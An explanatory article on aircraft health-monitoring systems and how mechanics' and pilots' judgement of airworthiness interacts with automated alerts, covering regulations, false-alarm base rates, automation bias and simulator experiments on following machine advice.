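# Automated health monitoring in aircraft maintenance and the judgement of crews about airworthiness

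## What the monitoring systems do and who decides that an aircraft may fly

Aircraft health monitoring uses onboard sensors and software to judge the condition of aircraft parts. Airlines, helicopter operators and air forces use it to find faults before they become failures, to tell mechanics which part to replace, and to eliminate inspections that rarely find anything. It supports, and in some cases replaces, people's judgement of airworthiness, which is whether an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is safe to fly. For most of the history of aviation, pilots and mechanics based that judgement on what they could see, hear, measure and look up in the aircraft's records, and they are still legally responsible for it.

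Most scheduled maintenance follows the calendar or a count of flight hours, whatever the state of the part. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) puts maintenance at up to 20% of an operator's direct operating cost and notes that most scheduled preventive tasks turn up nothing to fix. The researchers work for the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines, and they would like monitoring to replace more of those tasks. If sensors could show which parts need attention, mechanics could leave the rest alone, but that depends on how often the sensors are wrong and on what people do with the output.

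### From a reading to a signature

Suppose a bearing in a helicopter gearbox has begun to crack in its outer race, the ring inside which the rollers turn. An accelerometer on the gearbox casing converts the vibration into digital readings. Software filters them and reduces them to a condition indicator, a number that should rise or fall as the part deteriorates. For this bearing, the indicator might be the strength of the vibration at the frequency at which rollers pass over the crack. These steps replace almost no human work, because a mechanic could feel roughness when turning a shaft by hand, or hear a bad bearing late in its life, but could not sense a hairline crack inside a running gearbox. Meissner and colleagues list noise, faulty calibration and data lost in transmission as problems with the readings, and an error at the sensor can affect every later step.

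The software then compares the indicator with a threshold that engineers set beforehand. A reading beyond the threshold, called an exceedance, raises an alert. The mechanic at the aircraft used to judge whether a gearbox was behaving normally by comparing it with others he had known, but engineers now decide this in advance for the whole fleet. Some room for judgement remains because designers can set two levels, an alert that calls only for investigation and an alarm that calls for repair. The alert level is closer to the healthy range, so a worsening reading reaches it first.

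The software next diagnoses the problem using the trend, the maintenance records and the way the aircraft has flown. It usually lists several possible faults with a probability for each. Troubleshooting of this kind was once the core of a skilled mechanic's work, and a mechanic who receives a short list may well start with the list instead of examining the gearbox first. Some systems also estimate remaining useful life, the operating time left before the part fails. Underestimating it means replacing a good bearing too early, while overestimating it can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

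In the last automated step, the software recommends an action, such as replacing a bearing within 25 flight hours. The recommendation partly reflects business needs. Meissner and colleagues expect advisory software to weigh the supply of parts, the flying programme and cost along with the diagnosis, because they think there are too many options for a person to compare. They also want qualified staff to have access to the source data behind an alert, so that someone can confirm it or work out what it means. Without that access, a mechanic has little means of checking the advice before deciding whether to follow it.

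A planner turns the advice into a work order and a mechanic carries it out. Under the European rules on continuing airworthiness, *Annex I (Part-M)* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), anyone who maintains an aircraft may use only current, applicable maintenance data, which in practice means mainly the manufacturer's instructions. Meissner and colleagues conclude that automated recommendations will have to become part of that data. A mechanic who rejects a computer's advice may then be departing from approved instructions, which is not the case today.

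The process ends with the release to service, in which authorised maintenance staff sign a statement that the work meets the required standard and the aircraft may fly.

### The equipment

Few installations cover the whole of that chain. Much of the fault-finding on airliners begins with the built-in test, a check that an aircraft system runs on itself and reports as passed or failed. A central maintenance computer collects the results from across the aircraft, groups messages that seem to share a cause, and identifies the unit a mechanic should check first. A pass means only that the system met the conditions its designers wrote into the test. A loose connection that opens in the cold at altitude may close again in the hangar, so that the test passes even though the fault remains. The UK CAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Maintenance and Inspection* (2002), a digest from the British aviation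 regulator, listed self-testing equipment among the new developments that required technicians to know more than before, since old aircraft were still in the fleet.

Engine monitoring tracks temperatures, pressures and vibration over many flights, so that analysts can spot a slow drift that no single flight would reveal. On helicopters, a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) records vibration from the gearboxes and other rotating parts, along with data on how the crew has used the aircraft. Staff usually download the record and analyse it on the ground, so the pilots tend to learn nothing from it during the flight in which a fault develops.

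A chip detector is much simpler. It is a magnetic sensor in the oil system of an engine or gearbox that catches the metal particles gears and bearings shed as they wear. In some designs the particles close an electrical circuit and light a warning in the cockpit, and the crew has to decide in flight what it means. In others, a mechanic has to unscrew the detector to see whether it has caught any particles.

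Machine-learning services are the newest addition. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) describes software already in use to diagnose engines, predict failures in landing gear and hydraulics, find damage in images, and fit repairs into an aircraft's time at the gate. Other programs search years of logbook entries for recurring faults. The products the paper names include Honeywell's Ensemble engine monitor and a GE Aerospace tool that examines pictures of engine blades. The performance figures should be treated with caution. The claim that the blade tool halves inspection time comes from GE's own publicity, and the claim that prediction cuts unscheduled maintenance by 25% comes from a trade website. Neither figure measures how often the software flags a sound part or passes a bad one.

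Miller and colleagues write that the cautious phase of adoption is over. A few months earlier, Meissner and colleagues found that health monitoring was still being introduced slowly, and often only for non-critical systems or for extra tasks that scheduled maintenance had never covered. The two accounts are probably compatible, because software that helps to plan work can spread quickly, but replacing a scheduled inspection with software requires a regulator's permission, called a maintenance credit.

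### Informing, recommending and setting a status

The form of a system's output strongly affects how much judgement it leaves to people. A HUMS display that plots a rising condition indicator provides information, but an analyst still has to decide whether the rise matters. A maintenance computer that names the unit to replace makes a recommendation. Meissner and colleagues describe EASA's scale for artificial intelligence in aviation, and both systems would sit at the bottom of it. At level 1A software helps people gather and analyse data, at level 1B it helps them decide, and at both they keep full authority. At level 2B the software decides and acts under supervision, so people have only partial authority. At level 3B nobody can override it. Levels apply to functions rather than whole systems, so one installation can provide information about one part and make decisions about another.

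On that scale, a mechanic who receives a recommendation has given up no authority. But if it is four in the morning and the aircraft departs at six, the recommendation may be the only diagnosis anyone has time for.

A system sets the aircraft's status when, unless someone intervenes, its output determines whether the aircraft may leave. This does not require artificial intelligence. When a fault message appears before departure, the pilot or a mechanic looks up the item in the minimum equipment list, the approved list of equipment that may be out of order on a flight and the conditions that then apply. If the list does not allow the flight, the aircraft stays where it is until someone repairs the fault or shows that the message was wrong. The rule grounds the aircraft, but the message triggers the rule even if nobody believes the fault is real, and anyone who thinks the aircraft is sound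 then has to prove it.

### Who answers for the aircraft in law

Responsibility for deciding that an aircraft may fly rests with people, not machines, and in the United States it falls first on the pilot. eCFR's *§ 91.7 Civil aircraft airworthiness* (14 CFR 91.7) makes the pilot in command "responsible for determining whether that aircraft is in condition for safe flight". The rule also requires the pilot to discontinue the flight when unairworthy mechanical, electrical or structural conditions occur, so the duty continues after take-off. Because a pilot cannot look inside a gearbox, the decision has to rely on the instruments, the walk-round and the records.

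European law spreads the duty more widely. Under EASA's Part-M, an airline is responsible for the continuing airworthiness of its aircraft and for the pre-flight inspection, which a pilot or another qualified person may carry out. The aircraft commander enters known defects in the technical log and signs for them. The log also lists deferred defects so that the next commander knows about them. However, the commander generally does not decide how serious a defect is. Under UK CAA's *M.A.403 Aircraft defects*, the version of the rule that Britain kept after leaving the EU, only authorised certifying staff may decide whether a defect seriously endangers flight safety and whether its repair can wait, except that a pilot may apply the minimum equipment list. The rules for light aircraft are looser. UK CAA's *ML.A.403 Aircraft defects* lets the pilot defer defects in equipment that the aircraft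 is not required to carry, as well as some other defects.

Certifying staff also sign the release to service. Under the European requirements for maintenance organisations (Part-145), quoted in EASA's *roles and responsibilities of personnel involved in aircraft line and base maintenance* (2023), they issue the certificate once they have verified that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance "that was ordered". Verification means monitoring the work, helping with it and checking it. Its level may vary with the difficulty of the task and the mechanic's experience, but some verification is always required, and it cannot be limited to paperwork or done remotely. The ban on remote verification is hard to reconcile with remote monitoring. American guidance that Meissner and colleagues cite already provides for staff who verify the function of a system from its data without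 access to the aircraft, if they hold a mechanic's certificate. The same review finds that European qualification standards for certifying staff, which are written for manual inspection, do not seem to fit automated advice.

In the standard wording, which the UK CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance* reproduces, the person who signs for maintenance work considers the aircraft ready for release only "in respect to that work". The American rule for airlines, section 121.709, goes a little further. In the text published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2010), an authorised mechanic or repairman certifies that no known condition makes the aeroplane unairworthy and that, so far as the work is concerned, it is in condition for safe operation. A copy that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 has the same wording.

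The rules leave two gaps for monitoring. First, the American text depends on what is known, as does the current British rule, UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, which requires that there be no known non-compliances that endanger flight safety. It is unclear from either passage whether an unread alert on a ground server counts as known. Second, if the system raises no alert, nobody writes a work order, and unless some other task is due, no certifying engineer verifies or signs anything. There may therefore be no signature for the decision to leave a gearbox closed because its indicators look normal, although a person does sign for the repair that an alert prompts.

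### Needless maintenance and missed faults

A false alarm is an alert raised when the part is sound. A missed fault is a developing fault on which no one acts, either because the system gave no alert or because people did not act on the alert. Needless maintenance is work on a part that turns out to have been sound, with or without an alert to prompt it. The combinations look like this:

| Part | Alert | What people do | Outcome |
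|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | Leave it alone | Correct |
| Sound | No | Open or replace it on schedule | Needless maintenance without an alert |
| Sound | Yes | Replace it | False alarm and needless maintenance |
| Sound | Yes | Check the evidence and leave it | False alarm at small cost |
| Deteriorating | Yes | Repair it | Fault caught |
| Deteriorating | Yes | Nothing, or too little | Missed fault: people missed the alert |
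| Deteriorating | No | Nothing | Missed fault: the system missed it |
| Deteriorating | No | Find it by inspection | Fault caught without the system |

Engineers normally test a monitoring system with a smaller grid, which Meissner and colleagues reproduce. Its four cells are detected faults, false alarms, missed faults and correct rejections. The grid is suitable for testing a detector, but it doesn't record what people do with an alert. If a HUMS flags the cracked bearing and nobody reads the alert, the grid counts a detected fault even though the helicopter keeps flying with it. Better sensors would not solve that problem, and better training would not help if a crack never moved the indicator.

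Maintenance can be judged needless only in hindsight. A mechanic who opens a gearbox on a plausible alert and finds it healthy has made no mistake. But the work still costs money, and every time mechanics take a sound system apart, they may put it back wrongly. *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) describes a case from Eastern Airlines. In the early 1980s, the airline began to have mechanics remove and inspect the chip detectors on its engines at 22-hour intervals to protect the engines. In 1983, one of its L-1011 airliners, with 172 people aboard, took off with detectors that mechanics had refitted without their O-rings, the seals that keep the oil in. Oil leaked from all three engines. The crew shut one down, and the other two failed. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down and landed at Miami.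 Nobody was hurt.

Unaided inspection also produces both missed defects and false alarms. In an experiment by Erhart and colleagues, collected by Meissner and colleagues, the chance of detecting a dent ranged from about 70% for small dents on dirty, poorly lit surfaces to 96% for larger dents on clean, well-lit ones. Drury found that as inspectors take longer, the rate of missed defects falls exponentially while false alarms rise linearly, so beyond some point, extra time mostly adds false alarms.

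## Why alerts err and how people respond to them: the theory

Inspectors balance missed defects against false alarms when they decide how long to look. Engineers make a similar trade-off, once for the whole fleet, when they set a monitoring system's alert threshold.

### The threshold

The vibration indicator for the cracked gearbox bearing gives different readings even for sound bearings, because no two gearboxes are assembled in exactly the same way and because load and temperature affect vibration. Readings from cracked bearings vary too, and a small crack may barely move the indicator. If engineers plotted readings from many sound and many cracked bearings, they would see two overlapping humps. Any threshold within the overlap leaves some sound bearings above it and some cracked ones below it. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but causes more false alarms, and raising it does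 the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, engineers need a better sensor or a better calculation that separates the humps.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, showed the trade-off between misses and false alarms with a simulated system that warned student pilots when another aircraft was going to pass too close. In each run, 80 aircraft crossed the display, 46 of them real threats. With a neutral threshold, the system missed 10 threats and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms, so the total number of errors was still 20.

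Designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, as Wickens and Colcombe note. This assumption is reasonable for a helicopter gearbox. But the number of false alarms also depends on how many sound aircraft are monitored, and in aviation nearly all aircraft are sound.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 10,000 flights have a developing fault in some part. The monitoring system detects 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound flights. It therefore flags 4 of the 5 faults, misses 1, and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,995 sound flights. Mechanics receive about 104 alerts, of which 4 are correct, so an alert has about a 4% chance of being correct.

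This system gives the correct output on 99% of flights, yet about 96% of its alerts are false. This is possible because almost all of the correct outputs come from sound flights on which the system raised no alert. A system that never raised an alert would be correct on 99.95% of flights and would be useless. Anyone who reads a claim of "99% accuracy" for a monitoring product therefore needs to know how common the fault is to interpret the figure.

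Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They point out that collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false, even from a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

The alert still carries a lot of information. It raises the chance of a fault nearly 80-fold, from a starting point of 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. Having no alert is also informative, because it lowers the chance to about 0.01%, or one missed fault among some 9,900 flights without an alert.

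For simplicity, the example treats each flight as independent. A real crack grows over many flights, so a system that misses it on one flight may still detect it on a later one, if the part hasn't failed by then. A badly mounted accelerometer can trigger the same false alert every day until someone fixes it, and by then the mechanics may have stopped taking that indicator seriously.

### When a doubtful alert justifies an inspection

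An alert that is probably false can still justify an inspection. Let p be the probability that the part has a fault, C the cost of inspecting it, and L the loss that the inspection avoids if the fault is there. Inspecting saves p × L on average and costs C, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an inspection costs 5,000 and a failure in flight costs 5 million. An inspection is then worth its cost if the alert has more than a 0.1% chance of being true, and a 4% chance is far above that. Inspecting after all 104 alerts would cost 520,000 and avoid losses of 20 million, even though 100 of the inspections would find nothing.

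The same rule explains why monitoring can be worth having. Without it, the chance of a fault on any given flight is 0.05%, which is too low to justify an inspection. Inspecting before every flight would cost 50 million to avoid 25 million in losses. Monitoring picks out the 1% of flights on which the chance of a fault is high enough to make inspection worthwhile.

The result depends on the stakes. If the part were a valve whose failure only delays a flight, at a loss of 100,000, the bar would be 5% and the same alert would fall just short of it. *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"*, an article about psychological testing, defends this reasoning. It says that when most of the people who fail a test are in fact qualified, whether the test should still be used depends on the costs and payoffs of the possible outcomes. A high share of false positives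 is therefore not enough on its own to rule out a test.

Whether an alert justifies an inspection also depends on how rare the fault is. With the same detector and the original costs, if the fault occurs once in 100,000 flights, an alert is true about 0.08% of the time. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so inspecting is no longer worthwhile. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point in a paper on how much evidence scientists should demand before accepting a claim. They argue that a threshold cannot be set from the costs of error alone, without information about base rates. This is a difficulty for monitoring because engineers often have the fewest recorded cases of the faults that matter most.

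If an inspection finds only half of the faults present, the probability of a fault needed to justify inspecting doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Inspections can also do harm, as the missing O-rings on the Eastern Airlines L-1011 showed. If mechanics had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally expensive failure when they put the part back, the expected cost of each inspection would rise by 500 and the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. Neither change would justify ignoring the 4% alert.

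### A system that detects less may catch more

The calculation so far assumes that people act on every alert. Suppose instead that crews who see 25 false alarms for every real one act on only half of the alerts. The engineers respond by raising the threshold, so that the system detects 60% of faults and raises false alarms on 0.1% of sound flights. Crews come to trust it and act on 95% of its alerts. All of these figures are invented.

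| Per 10,000 flights | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults flagged | 4 | 3 |
| Faults not flagged | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | About 4% | About 23% |
| Share of alerts acted on | 50% | 95% |
| Faults caught | 2 | 2.85 |
| Needless inspections | About 50 | About 9.5 |

The system with the higher threshold flags fewer faults, but more of them get repaired, and it causes about a fifth as many needless inspections. A bench test would have favoured the system with the lower threshold.

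The outcome depends on the response rates. If crews acted on more than about 71% of the alerts from the lower threshold, that setting would again catch more faults. The table also assumes that crews ignore true and false alerts in equal proportion. But if experienced mechanics can recognise the alerts that come from a loose sensor, they might dismiss half of all alerts and still catch nearly all of the real faults.

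By the inspection rule, crews who ignore half of these alerts are making a mistake, because each time they give up an average saving of about 190,000 to avoid a cost of 5,000. Training that explained the arithmetic might persuade them to inspect more often. But an engineer who chooses a threshold has to plan for how crews actually behave, because the best threshold for crews who act on every alert may be a poor choice for crews who ignore some.

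Researchers disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who found that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiment, however, student pilots did better overall with the setting that gave four false alarms for every miss. But more than half of the aircraft in that experiment were real threats, so even at that setting most alerts (42 in 58) were true. The same setting may not work when only 4 alerts in 104 are true.

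### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published an article that gave this field much of its vocabulary. They used "misuse" for relying on automation too heavily and "disuse" for neglecting it. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which they traced to designers who had set thresholds without considering how rare the condition being detected was. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues adopted both terms in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, and said that operators often misuse and disuse automation.

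Misuse in maintenance is mostly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), a study from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), describes a mechanic who relies on a computer's diagnosis and neglects information that contradicts it. Suppose the maintenance computer wrongly identifies a valve controller as faulty, and the mechanic replaces it without looking at the corroded connector beside it. He has made a commission error by following wrong advice. If he notices that the oil looks odd but closes the cowling because the computer shows no message, he makes an omission error, which is a failure to act because nothing prompted him.

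People are most likely to rely on a machine in this way when they have several things to do at once, like a mechanic with a wheel to change and a departure in forty minutes. NLR's review cites research in which people attended to the tasks they did by hand at the expense of those they only supervised. The review also repeats a consultancy's finding that technicians who were actively troubleshooting caused only 6% of the in-flight shutdowns traceable to human error. The consultancy blamed most of the rest on people who had blindly trusted procedures and computers. The figure is weak evidence for that, because it comes without the share of working time that technicians spend troubleshooting. If that share is also 6%, one would expect about 6% of the errors to occur then.

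Disuse often begins with the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less, or later, to alarms that have often been false. Wickens and Colcombe think people are more likely to delay their response than to ignore the alarm, and that a delayed response can be more accurate because the situation has become clearer. In maintenance, for example, an analyst who sees one high vibration reading may sensibly wait a few flights to see whether the next readings are also high. Whether waiting is wise depends on how fast the fault can grow, and someone who is tired of an alarm may wait without considering that.

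A mechanic can be both too trusting and too suspicious of the same system, so misuse and disuse are not opposite ends of one scale. Wickens and Colcombe adopt a distinction from the psychologist Joachim Meyer between compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance. In the invented example, staff meet about 100 false alarms for each missed fault, and they may never learn of the miss if a later inspection or a scheduled replacement removes the part. They would therefore learn to doubt the alerts and trust the silence. The same mechanic could dismiss a true alert and also overlook a worn part because the system had not flagged it.

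### Skills that fall out of use

Automation bias and the cry-wolf effect concern how people treat a particular piece of advice. Automation can also slowly weaken their ability to reach a good judgement without that advice. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with operators in process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks tend to be the hard ones, and operators now come to them without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

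Bainbridge argued that people retrieve the knowledge needed for diagnosis efficiently only if they use it often, so an expert who merely watches an automated process gradually becomes less of an expert. She added that people acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Following a computer's advice does not help either, because it gives a person "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

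For aircraft maintenance, this means that mechanics who learned to trace faults with a wiring diagram and a meter may get out of practice, while those who have always begun with the computer's list of suspected causes may never have learned to do this. Research that NLR cites found that refresher training can slow or even prevent the loss of skill, but mechanics who never had the skill have nothing to refresh. NLR also borrows an example from Drury, the inspection researcher. A shop whose tills do the arithmetic can hire cashiers from a wider pool of people, but some of them may be unable to add up a bill when the till breaks down.

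How quickly troubleshooting skill fades is less certain than Bainbridge's account might suggest. According to the studies in NLR's review, people forget fixed procedures faster than skills that require active thought, so they may retain troubleshooting skill relatively well. But the review also reports that complex mental skills, which include troubleshooting, fade faster than complex manual ones.

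Bainbridge's argument also needs some adjustment to apply to mechanics in a hangar. Much of it concerns operators who must take over a process within seconds or minutes, with no time to work out what it is doing. A mechanic usually has longer, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The argument applies more directly to a pilot who sees a gearbox warning in flight, or a mechanic at the gate with passengers on board.

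Bainbridge's argument about supervision applies more directly. Companies install a computer because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. The person cannot repeat the calculation, so he can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. If his judgement were good enough for that, the company might not have needed the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A mechanic who receives a vibration alert is in much the same position, because he cannot feel a hairline crack through the gearbox casing.

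People cannot make up for this by watching closely, either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Staging artificial failures to keep them alert would teach them to distrust the system. She suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by steps that people can follow, even where another method would be technically better. Meissner and colleagues' demand that staff see the source data behind an alert is a modest version of the same idea.

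### Rules that make disagreement costly

A skilled, attentive mechanic may follow the computer's recommendation even when he correctly judges it to be wrong, because overruling it exposes him to blame. Suppose he believes that a flagged pump is sound. If he replaces it anyway, the airline pays for the pump and nobody blames him. If he leaves it and it fails, he will have to explain why he overruled the system. He therefore has reason to replace the pump even when he thinks the chance of failure is close to zero, whatever chance would justify replacement for the airline.

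Other pressures can lead people to skip inspections that are worth doing. A station manager whose bonus depends on punctual departures may treat a 5,000 inspection as though it cost 250,000. With a possible loss of 5,000,000, that raises the probability at which an inspection seems worthwhile from 0.1% to 5%, so the 4% alert no longer seems to justify one. Organisational rules can therefore cause both needless maintenance and missed faults, sometimes at the same airline, depending on who decides and what that person has to answer for.

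Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for managers and designers introducing automation without properly considering its effect on human performance. They observed that this tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the machine. Bainbridge had earlier pointed out that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. If computer recommendations became part of the approved maintenance data, a mechanic might still have sound judgement but would have lost the authority to use it. Better training in troubleshooting would do little for him, but a quick way to record disagreement without blame might help a great deal.

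Concern about status can also lead people to reject automation, even without false alarms. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with the importance of skill to the people who have it.

### The case for following the machine

If an aid is better than the person using it, following it is sensible, because a person who insists on their own opinion will make more mistakes. Much of the literature nonetheless treats reliance on a machine as a weakness.

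In a last invented example, a diagnostic computer identifies the right unit in 90 of 100 faults, and a mechanic working alone would identify it in 75. He will be right 90 times if he always follows the computer, but only 75 times if he overrules it whenever he disagrees. If their errors are independent, only the computer will be right in 22.5 cases and only the mechanic in 7.5, so when exactly one of them is right, it is the computer three times out of four.

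Counting commission errors can therefore be a misleading way to measure automation bias. The mechanic who always follows the computer makes 10 of them, but his policy is a good one because he still does better than he could alone. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people tend to rely too little on a highly reliable aid. They do better than they would unaided, but worse than they would if they depended on it completely. Wickens and Colcombe also cite studies in which people kept using an aid so unreliable that they would have done better to ignore it. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

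The argument for following the machine is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the 7.5 cases. A mechanic who could recognise them would raise the combined score from 90 to 97.5. To recognise them, he needs evidence that the computer lacks, such as the corroded connector or the knowledge that this aircraft flew through a thunderstorm the day before. He also needs to form his opinion independently. If he reads the computer's answer first and looks only for signs that agree with it, he will repeat its errors and the combined score will stay at 90.

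If years of following the computer eroded the mechanic's skill and reduced his own score from 75 to 50, he would be right in only 5 of the 10 cases that the computer gets wrong. Each decision to follow the computer might have been correct, but together they would have weakened the only check on it.

An independent check does not by itself justify dismissing an alert, either. Suppose a mechanic follows each of the 104 alerts with a quick look that catches 90% of faults and clears 95% of sound parts. If he finds something, the chance of a real fault rises from 4% to about 42%. If he finds nothing, it falls to about 0.4%, which is still four times the 0.1% threshold. Given these costs, he should carry out the full inspection even when he finds nothing and the gearbox is probably sound.

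Whether reliance is justified therefore depends on how a person came to rely on the machine and what would change his mind. A mechanic whose reliance is justified has reason to believe that the system is good at detecting this kind of fault. For rare faults, that reason must come from the record of many aircraft, because one person sees too few cases to judge. He relies on the system less where its record is poor, checks more when the stakes are high, and changes his decision when strong evidence contradicts it. A mechanic whose judgement has been displaced would have made the same decision whatever the connector looked like.

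The outcome of a single job rarely shows whether a mechanic checked the computer's advice before acting on it. Suppose two mechanics each replace a controller on the computer's advice. One first inspects the connector, finds it clean, and knows that the computer is usually right about this controller, while the other never looks at the connector. If the workshop finds nothing wrong with either unit, it will record both removals as "no fault found".

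## Controlled experiments on following and ignoring a machine's diagnosis

In an experiment, the researcher knows whether the machine's advice is right and decides what other evidence people can see. Workshop records don't show whether the advice was right or what other evidence people saw. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with pilots and students in flight simulators or simulated control rooms. Hardly any involve mechanics, so anyone who applies the results to a hangar has to allow for differences in the people and the setting.

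### Pilots and engine trouble

Some of the earliest work concerned checklists. Like a computerised troubleshooting manual, an electronic checklist gives instructions and displays the state of the equipment. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, put twelve crews from one major airline through a routine four-leg trip in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one on which they had to acknowledge every item, and four used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items as complete automatically. The researchers suspected that the last version, which left the crew the least to do, might have a drawback.

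*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined how crews in a simulation dealt with an engine problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that 75% of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one, whereas a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey reports that crews shut down the wrong engine. Mosier and her colleagues concluded that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information for themselves.

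The numbers are too small to support that conclusion on their own. Only four crews used each type of checklist, so the percentages amount to three crews against one. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of these eight crews were going to shut down an engine anyway, at least three of those four would be in the automatic group by chance about one time in four. The explanation is still plausible. A crew working from paper has to look at the instruments to answer each item, whereas a crew whose checklist has already marked the items complete can go straight to the next action. A mechanic whose screen fills in a voltage that he used to measure himself is in a similar position.

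In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave a false engine-fire warning to pilots who were used to cockpits with electronic displays. According to Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire would also show on five other indicators. During the flight, the system that displays engine readings and alerts showed a fire warning, but the other indicators did not confirm it. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

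When they had time to think, these pilots rejected one possible defence of the shutdown, which is that a doubtful alert can justify action if the possible loss is large enough. Their answers may describe the rule they believed in rather than what they do when a fire warning appears and they still have to fly the aircraft. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect was due to modern automation, because every pilot had the electronic message. Pilots with an old-fashioned fire bell might have shut the engine down just as readily.

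Perhaps more troubling, Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were liable to recall signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports checking the exhaust temperature before shutting down an engine may not have done so. The same could be true of a mechanic who explains why he replaced a pump, which is a reason for caution about interviews and witness statements after accidents.

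### Accountability imposed and felt

Mosier and colleagues tested whether accountability makes pilots check automation, a question that also matters for mechanics, who are legally answerable for the releases to service they sign. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance than others had no significant effect. The researchers then looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt. Those with a strong sense of accountability were more likely to compare the automation with other evidence and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. The experiment with pilots may be an earlier account of the same work, so it should not count as a full replication.

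The association does not establish that feeling accountable causes people to check. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, or people may have reported feeling more responsible because they had noticed themselves checking. A signature may still be useful even though imposed accountability failed in the experiments, because a certifying engineer risks his licence, which is more serious than the embarrassment a volunteer risks when justifying his decisions to a researcher. The experiments also held people accountable for using the automation well, whereas an employer may blame an engineer for overruling it.

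### The same task with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured an aid's effect on performance by comparing students who had the aid with students who did the same task without it. Each of the 80 students completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

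Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It was right for 88 of the 100 events, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Skitka told these students beforehand that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Anyone who looked at the gauges and the map would therefore have known what to do.

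Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt. Those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. These are high error rates, and accounts of the experiment often stop there, but the students with the aid did better overall:

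| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events for which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events for which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the others. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which events matter most. It would be a bad one if, for example, the 12 were developing cracks and the 88 were worn seat cushions.

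A student who used the aid's prompts and also watched the gauges as closely as the unaided group could have scored about 95, but the aided group scored almost exactly the same as the aid. The hypothetical mechanic who looked only for signs that agreed with the computer had the same result.

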